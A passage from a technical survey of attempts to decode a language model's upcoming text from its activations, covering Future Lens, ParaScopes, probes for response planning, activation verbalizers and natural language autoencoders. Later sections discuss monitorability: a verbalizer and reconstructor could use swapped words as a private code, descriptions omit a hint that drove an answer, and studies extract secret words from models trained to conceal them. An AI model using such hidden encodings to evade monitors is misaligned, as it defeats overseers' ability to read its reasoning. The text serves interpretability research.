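and Fano's inequality turns an exact-match rate into a limit on H(X|h). In the earlier illustration, with 92% exact matches among 2¹¹² equally likely passages, the limit is 9.4 bits. The embedding therefore holds all but at most 9.4 bits of whatever the passage reveals about the text after it.

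This guarantee weakens quickly as the exact-match rate falls. PILS recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly from a single final-layer state. Under the same assumptions, that rate allows a loss of 86 bits, which could be more than the passage reveals about future text. Even perfect recovery guarantees only as much information about future text as the prompt contains, which may be very little.

No recovery rate gives an upper bound on the information an activation contains about future text. The prompt and the sampling settings determine that bound, and a failed attack doesn't lower it. For example, almost every attempt to recover the exact text from an activation that stored only a position in the pattern 0, 1, R would fail, yet the activation would contain all the available information about later tokens.

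A recovery rate also does not bound usable information, unless the permitted decoders can run the model on the prompt they recover. SIPIT's guarantee covers untrained networks as well as trained ones, so an attacker could recover every prompt from a model even if a linear decoder could predict almost nothing about future text from its activations.

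## How much upcoming text decoders have recovered

Recovery rates for past text put no upper limit on how much information activations contain about future text, so researchers have to try decoding future text directly. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt, predicted the next few tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

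### A few tokens ahead

Pal and colleagues compared four decoders. Two were linear maps from a hidden state, one predicting GPT-J's final-layer state a few tokens later and the other predicting the probabilities of the later tokens directly. The other two used GPT-J itself. The researchers took a hidden state from one text, substituted it for the last token's state in an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. For example, if they move the state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into the prompt "Tell me something about" and the model writes "New York City", the state must have contained something about New York. One of these two decoders used ordinary prompts, and the other used ten vectors trained to bring out upcoming tokens.

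The table shows how often each decoder's top choice matched GPT-J's own.

| Decoder | Second token ahead | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant into trained prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Transplant into ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to a later state | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |

The linear maps become less accurate for more distant tokens, but the ordinary prompts become more accurate, probably because the transplant methods also give the model the actual tokens in between. For example, when the model predicts "City", it has both the transplanted state and the words "New York". The 46.9% accuracy for the fourth token is therefore poor evidence that one state holds a four-token phrase. Even for the second token, the decoder is given the first, and a baseline built only from counts of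 token pairs was right 20.1% of the time.

The test positions were also fairly easy, because they included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The trained prompt's accuracy on the second token was 26% where the model was less than 30% confident about the next token, and 95% where it was more than 90% confident. Accuracy on the second token peaked at layer 14, halfway through the model, whereas the next token was easiest to decode from the last layer.

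Some later words are easier to decode because the model needs them to choose its next token. Choosing between "a" and "an", for example, requires some idea of the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a Future Lens decoder at the point where models make this choice. In late layers, the decoder's top-five agreement with the models' predictions for the word after the article peaked at around 90%, far higher than at randomly chosen positions. Here too, the test used only cases where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly.

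In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) studied upcoming paragraphs rather than individual tokens. They transplanted the activations at a double line break into a new context and found that this transferred significant information about the paragraph that came next in the original text.

### ParaScopes

In October 2025, Pochinkov and a new team developed this idea in *ParaScopes*. They used one model to turn web pages into a million writing prompts. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then responded to each prompt at a temperature of 0.3, which is low enough to make the responses fairly predictable. Splitting the responses at double line breaks gave about ten million paragraphs. The decoders read the activations at the break before each paragraph.

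The first of the two decoders, Continuation ParaScope, needs no training. Pochinkov and colleagues gave a copy of Llama a prompt containing only a start marker and a double line break. At every layer, they replaced the activations at the break with those saved from the original text, then had the copy generate up to 128 tokens. The copy has no access to the original text, so anything it gets right beyond chance has to come from the saved activations.

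The second decoder, TAE ParaScope, uses the text autoencoder SONAR, which represents text as vectors of 1,024 numbers. The team trained a linear map to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from the activations at the paragraph break, and SONAR's decoder then turned the predicted vector into text. The map's input is what the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the last 12 layers added to the residual stream. That makes 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, so the map has about 75 million weights, which the team fitted on 100,000 examples. Replacing the linear map with a neural network did not improve the results.

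To interpret the results, the team needed to know what very bad and very good predictions would score. They used four comparisons:

- A blank prompt, for which Llama writes a paragraph without any information about the original.
- Revealed tokens, for which Llama gets the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph and nothing before them. The team left out paragraphs so short that this would give away more than half the text.
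- Regeneration, for which Llama gets the whole original context and writes the paragraph again.
- A SONAR round trip, which encodes the real paragraph and decodes it again.

Regeneration gives the practical ceiling for a decoder. The round trip shows how much SONAR loses even when it starts from the right vector.

The table gives the mean cosine similarity between each output and the real paragraph, both embedded with a Qwen embedding model. The last column shows how much of the gap between the blank prompt and regeneration each method closes. For the linear map, this is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20), or 56%.

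| Method | Mean cosine similarity | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 0% |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 37% |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 48% |
| TAE ParaScope (linear map) | 0.55 | 56% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 100% |
| SONAR round trip | 0.94 | 119% |

The team also scored the outputs with BLEURT, a trained model that rates how closely two texts match in meaning. By the same calculation, the continuation method closes 40% of the gap, five revealed tokens close 48%, and the linear map closes 50%. The linear map's lead over five revealed tokens is small, and on BLEURT it is only two percentage points.

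Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text. They mean that the decoded paragraphs resemble the real ones about as much as paragraphs that Llama writes after seeing five tokens, not that anyone can read the next five tokens from the activations. How much five tokens reveal about a paragraph varies a lot. One test paragraph began "Understanding your migraine triggers is", which reveals the subject, while another began "In the meantime, startups and", which could continue in almost any way.

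The comparison may also unfairly favor the baseline, which reveals the first few tokens of a text. The team warns that embedding models give those tokens too much weight.

### What the similarity scores measure

Closing 56% of the gap in cosine similarity doesn't mean recovering 56% of the information. Identifying one topic out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, and getting the topic right raises the similarity a lot. Specifying the date and guest list of a conference could take many more bits but would probably change the similarity much less.

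The scale also depends on the embedding model. With a different one, the continuation method scored 0.33 instead of 0.43, while regeneration still scored 0.82. The number of bits in an activation can't depend on which model someone uses to compare the texts afterwards.

Nor do the scores measure usable information, which depends on the probability that a decoder assigns to the real paragraph.

Regeneration is not a strict ceiling on cosine similarity either. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely continuations whose vectors are perpendicular. A regenerated paragraph matches the real one half the time, so its average similarity is 0.5. A decoder that always outputs the average of the two vectors has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with whichever one occurs, so it scores higher than regeneration without any information about which continuation was drawn. TAE ParaScope can't fully benefit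 from this, because SONAR decodes the predicted vector into a single text before the comparison. But some of its outputs may be so vague because the predicted vector lies between several possible paragraphs.

The newer *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) addresses this problem directly. It has a Qwen model answer each prompt several times and averages the activations over the tokens of each answer. It then trains one kind of decoder to predict the mean of these averages from the prompt's activations, and another to predict their distribution. When there are two separate possibilities, the second kind can represent both, while the first would predict a point between them.

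### Subjects, details and outlines

Pochinkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the decoded paragraphs with the real ones. By this measure, the linear map was good at finding the general subject. Its paragraph was at least in a related field, as archaeology is to history, in 76% of cases. The figure was 43% for the continuation method, 51% for ten revealed tokens, 4% for a blank prompt and 99% for regeneration.

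The decoders were much worse at details. Output from both shared at least some basic details with the real paragraph a little over half the time, about the same as with five revealed tokens. When the judge's criteria also included some supporting facts, the linear map succeeded in only 3% of cases and the continuation method in 15%, compared with 17% for five revealed tokens. Even regeneration reached only 79%, because the model often generates different facts the second time.

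The method with the higher cosine similarity recovered fewer specific facts. The two decoders tended to do well on different paragraphs, with a rank correlation of only 0.43 between their scores. Each probably misses information that the other finds, so a better decoder could probably recover more from these activations than either did.

The linear map and the continuation method produced text in different styles. In one example, the real paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference, held in Toronto from 13 to 16 May with over 200 participants. The linear map produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, while the continuation method produced a template for a conference report with blanks for the year, location and field. In the migraine example, the linear map produced text about managing migraines, and the continuation method gave fluent advice about sleep.

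Whole documents were harder to recover. The team had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each response as a short outline and trained another linear map to predict the outline's SONAR vector from the activations just after the prompt. Of the decoded outlines, 61% had a subject at least loosely similar to the real outline's, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it. For a text about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the decoder produced an outline about small dinosaurs. For one about student loans, it kept repeating "Increased Expenditure".

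Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the model does little planning at this scale. SONAR could also be part of the problem. The team compared the decoded outlines with ones that another model wrote from the full text, but this comparison doesn't measure how much information SONAR loses when it stores an outline in one vector.

### Layers and positions

The *ParaScopes* paper reports that information about the next paragraph is concentrated between 60% and 80% of the model's depth. The test covered 42 layers, so this result doesn't come from Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that the team also used to compare positions, has 42 layers.

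For the layer test, the team asked the model to write 50 words about cleaning a house, followed by 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the activations at the paragraph break in each case. Then they combined the two sets, taking the layers up to some point from one case and the rest from the other, and used the continuation method to see which topic the model would write about.

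Moving the switch point within the first 25 layers changed similarity by less than 0.05, while moving it between layers 25 and 35 changed similarity by 0.15 to 0.25. Another jump of about 0.1 occurred at the last layer, which the team attributes to that layer's direct effect on the first token of the paragraph.

The pattern is clear, but it comes from one pair of topics, and the comparison used only the best match out of 64 outputs. The linear map for Llama can't confirm the pattern because it used only the last 12 layers, which begin about 57% of the way through the model.

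To compare token positions, the team had the model write a paragraph on each topic in 20 pairs, then applied the continuation method to tokens up to ten places before and after the break between the two paragraphs. Average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The 0.65 is less surprising because the model had already written some of the second paragraph by then.

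The jump occurred even though the prompt had mentioned both topics from the start. By the injectivity theorem, the states just before the break should therefore identify the second topic, but the decoder recovered almost nothing about it from them. This decoder could use the information only once the model processed the break.

The break itself seems to cause part of the change. When the team inserted a paragraph break five tokens early, the decoded text had a similarity of 0.45 to the original second paragraph, compared with 0.62 for a break in the original place and 0.31 for one five tokens late. These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.48 from the first test, although both tests include the original position. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the model as fairly short-sighted because it seems to prepare for a paragraph only as it reaches it. They also note that a decoder that reads one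 position at a time would miss any plan spread over many tokens.

### When the task requires looking ahead

Writing an open-ended essay may require little preparation beyond the next paragraph. In September 2025, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared tasks that require different amounts of preparation. They used models the size of GPT-3 Small (about 125 million parameters) and measured how much information their compressed codes for the prompt contained about the model's state at later tokens.

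In their artificial grammar, where mostly local rules determine the next token, this information declined quickly, even in a larger model with 300 million parameters. In the route-finding task, it didn't decline steadily. When two nodes were missing between the start and the goal, the codes contained more information about the second node than about the first. The team suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

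For longer routes, which had four nodes to fill in, the codes contained a comparatively large amount of information about all four, even though the standard model found a correct route only 60% of the time. A version trained to predict several tokens at once found a correct route 85% of the time, and its information was spread slightly more evenly over the route.

These codes summarise every position in the prompt and every layer except the last, so the results don't show what a single state contains. In a separate test on ordinary web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the last 16 positions of the prompt revealed the most about the model's next token, and that most of this information was also available from the final position alone. The test doesn't show whether the same is true for an upcoming paragraph.

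Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for properties of a whole response instead of its wording. (This is not the team behind Token Basis Selection.) They trained small neural networks to predict six properties from the activations at the end of the prompt:

- the length of the response in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals the model would introduce into a story
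- which of five options it would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The experiments used eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four of them trained to follow instructions. The predictions beat chance on all the tasks with fixed options, where guessing would be right 25%, 20% or 50% of the time. For the instruction-trained models, predicted lengths and step counts also correlated strongly with the real ones. When the prediction networks were tested on a different dataset for the same task, accuracy fell but stayed above chance.

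Networks with only about 8 hidden units were enough to decode correctness, with 16 enough for length and number of steps, and 32 for the animal or the chosen option. Length and number of steps were easiest to decode from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option from later layers.

In these experiments the model always chose the most probable token, so none of these properties depended on a random draw. The story task required only one more sentence, so it tested looking ahead by a handful of words. When the team tried the same decoders at later points in the response, accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

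### Larger models and longer horizons

Dong, Zhou and colleagues repeated the length and animal tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Within each of four model families, the larger models were easier to decode, but a larger model from one family could be harder to decode than a smaller one from another.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports similar evidence for rhymes, but only in some models. Swapping the activation at a line break changed the upcoming rhyme in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but not in its smaller versions or in any Llama 3 model up to 70 billion parameters.

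The story experiment by Jung and colleagues, which used models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, gives the longest horizon in ordinary prose. The stories averaged about 12 events, so four events ahead is roughly a third of a story. In Gemma, the decoders predicted event types up to nine events ahead better than base rates alone, although few stories were long enough to test the largest distances.

However, the target is very coarse, since the decoder only has to predict whether an event will change a character's inner life, a relationship or the outside world. The team scored these predictions by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the decoder gives higher scores to the cases where that type of event comes next. For the next event, the four models scored 0.64 to 0.75, or 0.19 to 0.28 above base rates.

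A decoder that used only an embedding of the story so far achieved 57% to 81% of that gain, depending on the model. The activations added the most in OLMo, where they raised the score by a further 0.09.

Models that reason step by step offer a different test, because the final answer can come thousands of tokens after the hidden state being decoded. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B and of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to reason. On 12 tasks, from general knowledge to logic puzzles, they tried to predict the final answer at every point in the reasoning. (The Xu and colleagues who proposed usable information are a different group.)

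One task was to decide whether a certain digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the decoder's accuracy was no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On a task that asks whether two points in a network are connected, the decoder could read the answer only after the model had written out a full path or cycle. On easier questions, the first few tokens of reasoning gave some indication of the answer, but the decoder's predictions became stable only near the end.

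The prompt already contained this information, since the list of digits determines whether the count is odd or even. But the decoder couldn't count the digits, and apparently the model hadn't yet done so either. The models also did little better than chance on this task when the team asked them to answer immediately, without reasoning.

For both models, the decoders worked best somewhere between the middle and the last layer, and the team used layers at 75% of depth for its main results. That depth is within the range found in Gemma 2 9B but later than the halfway point that worked best in GPT-J.

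### Past and future recovery side by side

The table compares some of these results with the inversion attacks. It includes attacks that read every position and attacks that read only one, because most future-text decoders are closer to the second kind.

| Text | Source | Model | Layers read | Positions read | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | One | All | 20-token prompts | 100% exact match |
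| Past | Token Basis Selection | Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | All | Prompts of up to 63 tokens | 31.7% exact match; token F1 69.1 |
| Past | Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Best single layer | Last | 16-token passages | ROUGE-1 0.46 |
| Past | Badger | Llama, 1B | Last | Last | 64-token texts | 11% of tokens in the right place |
| Future | Pal and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 14 of 28 | One | Second token ahead | 48.4% agreement with the model |
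| Future | Pochinkov and colleagues, continuation | Llama 3.2 3B | All 28 | Paragraph break | Next paragraph | Cosine 0.43 (regeneration 0.82) |
| Future | Pochinkov and colleagues, linear map | Llama 3.2 3B | Last 12 of 28 | Paragraph break | Next paragraph | Cosine 0.55 (regeneration 0.82) |
| Future | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | GPT-3 Small size | All but the last | All | State ten tokens ahead, grammar | About a fifth of the initial information |
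| Future | Jung and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | One, chosen in validation | End of an event | Types of the next event | Average precision 0.75 (base rate 0.47) |
| Future | Xu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, retrained | 21 of 28 | One | Odd or even count | About 50% until the last digit, then over 90% |

SIPIT reads a separate state for every token it recovers, while the linear map predicts a whole paragraph from the activations at one position, so SIPIT's 100% and the linear map's 0.55 don't show that models hold far more past text than future text. Past text is also hard to recover from a single state. Zhao and colleagues' decoder, tested on a Llama 3.2 model of the same size as the one in *ParaScopes*, recovered only about half of the words in 16-token passages and fewer in longer ones.

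Even these two studies can't be compared directly, because one counts shared words and the other compares meanings. A paragraph can have a high cosine similarity to the original but share few words with it. Zhao and colleagues also use one layer at a time, whereas the linear map uses twelve. Only the future-text scores have a practical ceiling below a perfect match.

The results for future text are hard to compare because the experiments used different sampling settings. Dong, Zhou and colleagues removed randomness, Pochinkov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and Jung and colleagues sampled at 0.9. A decoder could therefore do equally well relative to what is predictable in all three experiments and still get quite different scores.

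A fair test would decode both the preceding and the following text from the same activation, using the same kind of decoder and the same metric. The closest so far is one example from *ParaScopes*, in which Gemma 2 9B wrote a paragraph about blockchain and then one about ancient Mayan architecture. At the break between them, the continuation method's outputs had a similarity of 0.20 to 0.30 to the blockchain paragraph and 0.50 to 0.60 to the architecture paragraph.

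By this measure, the upcoming paragraph was easier to recover than the one the model had just written. That doesn't necessarily mean the activation contains more about the upcoming paragraph, because the continuation method has the model write what comes next and never has it repeat what came before. An inverter trained on the same activation might well recover the previous paragraph more easily.

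## Telling a plan from a reread prompt or a decoder's guess

A correct forecast of upcoming text doesn't prove that the model planned that text. Suppose a model has read a request for a borscht recipe, and a decoder predicts from one activation that the next paragraph will mention beetroot. The decoder could be right for any of these reasons:

- A plan: the activation represents beetroot, and the model uses this when it writes the paragraph.
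- The prompt: the decoder recovers the word "borscht" from the activation and works out for itself what goes into borscht.
- The decoder's own knowledge: many texts in the experiment are about beetroot, so the decoder would have said "beetroot" whatever activation it received.

Experimenters can measure how well the decoder does by guessing alone if they give it activations from unrelated texts, much as Zhao and colleagues did for past text. Rereading the prompt is harder to rule out, because a decoder that recovers the prompt and runs the model on it can predict the future text well without finding a plan.

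### Answering from the text alone

Verbalizers are especially hard to test because they are full language models, which can recall facts and continue texts on their own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a second copy of that model, which then answers a question about the activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every position and also trains the copy to answer questions about them.

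Earlier researchers had tested both methods on simple facts. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target model's activations. Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B the same questions but gave it the text instead of the activations. It got 64% right on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes got 38%. For Ministral 8B, the averages were 68% for the text alone, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

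The team then tested whether the activations held enough of the text to explain these scores. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and used it to reconstruct each text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered from the reconstruction.

| Question | Original text | LIT | Recovered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 79% | 82% |
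| Country a food comes from | 58% | 45% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 59% | 66% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 76% | 84% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 43% | 41% | 42% |

The recovered text scored within a percentage point of the original. LIT scored eight points higher on each of the two questions about athletes. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LIT had learned to answer briefly, while ordinary Llama often rambles.

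With a single activation, an inverter recovers much less of the text, but answers based on its output still beat Patchscopes on three of the six questions. That comparison favored Patchscopes, because Li and colleagues ran it once for every layer of the verbalizer and counted it as correct if any attempt was right. When they ran it only once, from the same layer as the inverter, it scored 6% to 16% and did worse than the inverter-based answers on five of the six questions.

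A verbalizer could pass this benchmark by recovering only the prompt from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore invented people and taught facts about them to the target model only. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so a person's name was a clue to their country. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the team shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target model on them, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, although the new target model had learned only the shuffled ones.

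In another version, both the people and their attributes were made up, and both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. They began to answer correctly only after the team taught them the same kind of facts. LIT then averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35% on a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute.

Next, the team gave the verbalizers that had been taught the facts activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the invented people. A verbalizer that relied only on the activations should have recovered none of the facts, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, slightly more than before. Apparently they recovered a name from the activations and supplied the rest from their own training. A simple probe trained on activations from the target model that had learned the facts averaged 25%, so those activations probably did contain some of this knowledge.

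The verbalizer may have scored zero on made-up attributes partly because it would have had to produce words it had never seen. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the test with real foods, sports and countries assigned to invented people. Their oracles are verbalizers trained on about a million varied examples, including some where the oracle must produce up to 20 tokens from before or after the given activations.

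Without learning any of the facts, the oracles for open models got about 14% of the answers right, compared with 5% for untrained verbalizers. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. Another test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle can therefore extract some knowledge that is not in the prompt, but it is wrong most of the time and rarely flags uncertain answers.

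### A control for future-text decoders

The inversion test can be adapted to future text. An experimenter would train an inverter on exactly the activations that the future-text decoder reads, recover a prompt *X̂* from them, and give only *X̂* to a second predictor. If that predictor forecasts *Y* as well as the decoder does, the decoder's success doesn't require a plan. In terms of usable information, the quantity of interest is

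H_V(Y|X̂) − H_V(Y|X̂, h),

which is the number of bits that the activation saves a decoder that already has the recovered prompt.

The result depends on how good the inverter and the predictor are. A weak inverter makes the control too easy to beat, because the decoder may pick up a topic that the inverter missed, so experimenters should also run the test with the true prompt. A strong predictor can work out from the prompt what the model would have planned, so a tie with it doesn't show whether the activation contained a plan. If the predictor is the target model itself and gets the true prompt, the control regenerates the text, and no decoder is likely to beat that. The fairest comparison gives the predictor about as much computing power as the decoder, for instance by fitting one linear map from the activation and another from an embedding of the recovered text.

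*ParaScopes* didn't include this control in its main comparison. Pochinkov and colleagues used a blank prompt, which is a reasonable test of guessing for the continuation method. But the linear map learned from its training examples what paragraphs in this collection tend to be about, so it needs its own baseline, such as the same map applied to activations from other texts. Jung and colleagues did compare their decoders with a text-only predictor, which accounted for most of the decoders' advantage over base rates.

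One result from *ParaScopes* suggests that the continuation method did more than reread the prompt. In the test with two topics, it recovered the second topic only at the paragraph break, whereas a decoder that extracted the prompt could have found it a few tokens earlier. A likely explanation is that attention copies the topic from the prompt to the break just when it is needed. In that case the model itself reread the prompt, and whether the copy counts as a plan depends on whether the model goes on to use it.

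### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a verbalizer that learns without questions and answers. It is trained together with a second model, the reconstructor, and both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to reproduce the activation.

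If ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor does well with it. The team measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so a reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The finished systems for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

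This objective doesn't require readable English, and a verbalizer that starts as an unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense. So the team first cut texts off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one, and trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the last activation. This warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries.

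The warm start matters for claims about future text because its instructions asked Opus what a language model would be thinking about as it predicted the next words, rather than for a plain summary. The team says the instructions deliberately lead "the witness". One text, on Korean history, broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name "Joseon" had to be completed and that the account of a cabinet meeting would probably include quoted dialogue. Opus made these forecasts from the text, and the verbalizer learned to present such forecasts as descriptions of an activation.

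Reinforcement learning then favours whatever helps the reconstructor. A statement about a real plan might help, but so would a quotation from the prompt. The reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers, so it could in principle recompute the activation from the exact prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word. The 500-token limit prevents them from copying all of a longer context.

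The descriptions also contain a substantial share of false claims about the context, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Most of the false claims are close to the truth. For the text on Korean history, the verbalizer's description included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

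The team's accuracy tests can't show whether a verbalizer is reading a plan or rereading the prompt. The team acknowledges that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all of them, and uses them only to compare verbalizers with each other. It also warns that a verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation represents.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

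Editing a description and observing what the model then writes gives better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "had to grab it". Opus normally ends the second line with "a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit.

The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the team added the difference between them to the model's activation only at the line break. When the added vector was large enough, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other attempts produced odd lines, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

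So the activation at the line break can influence a word several tokens later. The experiment is weaker evidence that the original description reported a plan, because a verbalizer could have guessed "rabbit" from "carrot" and "grab it", and the edited description would still have produced a vector that pushes the model towards "mouse". The team points out that this vector might make "mouse" more likely in general.

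Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, perhaps because its plan is spread over several tokens or matters more at another layer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The autoencoder for that test was trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the model's rhyme planning.

Another edit didn't name the desired output. The team asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting vector, odd answers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest more cautiously that the vector may carry the content of the edit,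 so that Opus responds much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice, but the experiment doesn't establish that the activation represents a belief about rewards.

### Evaluations from October and November 2026

Šekrst and Geld's main argument, published in October, is that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction score would stay the same, but a human reader would misunderstand every description that mentions either animal. So no FVE is high enough to guarantee that the descriptions are true when read as ordinary English.

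Denamganaï then measured how much the descriptions help a reader. For about 95 real conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, a generator wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A language model judge had to pick the true account. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than it did with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means it was always right, so the score excludes what the judge could guess.

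The judge scored 92% to 100% with the transcript, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the autoencoder's description. Readers did much better at using the descriptions to identify which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. The problem isn't specific to autoencoders, since the judge scored only 19% with an activation oracle's answers. A private code doesn't seem to explain the failure for Qwen either, because a reconstructor that had never trained with this verbalizer worked just as well on its descriptions.

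These accounts concern the conversation, which anyone with the transcript can check. Denamganaï also tested for a fact about the model's processing, whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint gives the correct label. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint. A verbalizer's failure to mention a plan is therefore poor evidence that the activations don't contain one.

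Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. In their hint test on Qwen3-8B, neither better autoencoders nor longer training helped. Denamganaï's probe results suggest the opposite, but they come from different models and a different task. Running a probe on Bazzani and Mossing's activations would help settle the question.

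Their most interesting result is evidence that the verbalizer does more than repeat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. A verbalizer that only repeated the text would hardly have improved on it. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The activations made the information easier for Qwen to report, but a stronger model could find it in the text.

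Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful. All their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, descriptions became less informative about a book's period and the techniques behind the model's answers to maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They note that repeating the context word for word would satisfy the training objective. Fifty extra rounds in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions much more accurate, but longer training of this kind made them vague.

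Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested verbalizers on vectors that no text had produced. They combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the verbalizer's description named the expected answer, "queen". The description named it 80% to 87% of the time across four models, and almost never included the subtracted word. To rule out simple association, they also calculated the rate for only those cases where the activation for the third word ("woman") never prompted the answer by itself, and it was still 77% to 82%.

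The same team took models trained to hide a secret word and subtracted the original model's activations from theirs. For most of these models, a verbalizer's description of the difference revealed the word, even though the prompt didn't contain it. So verbalizers can read something in an activation besides the prompt. But the models had learned the word in training, and the test didn't involve any particular text that a model was about to write.

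### Decoding every step at once

A decoder that writes its forecast one token at a time can build a plan as it goes. If it correctly decodes "He packed his skis" from an activation, it can add "and drove to the mountains" without further information from the activation. The decoded text then looks like a long plan, even though only the first few words came from the activation.

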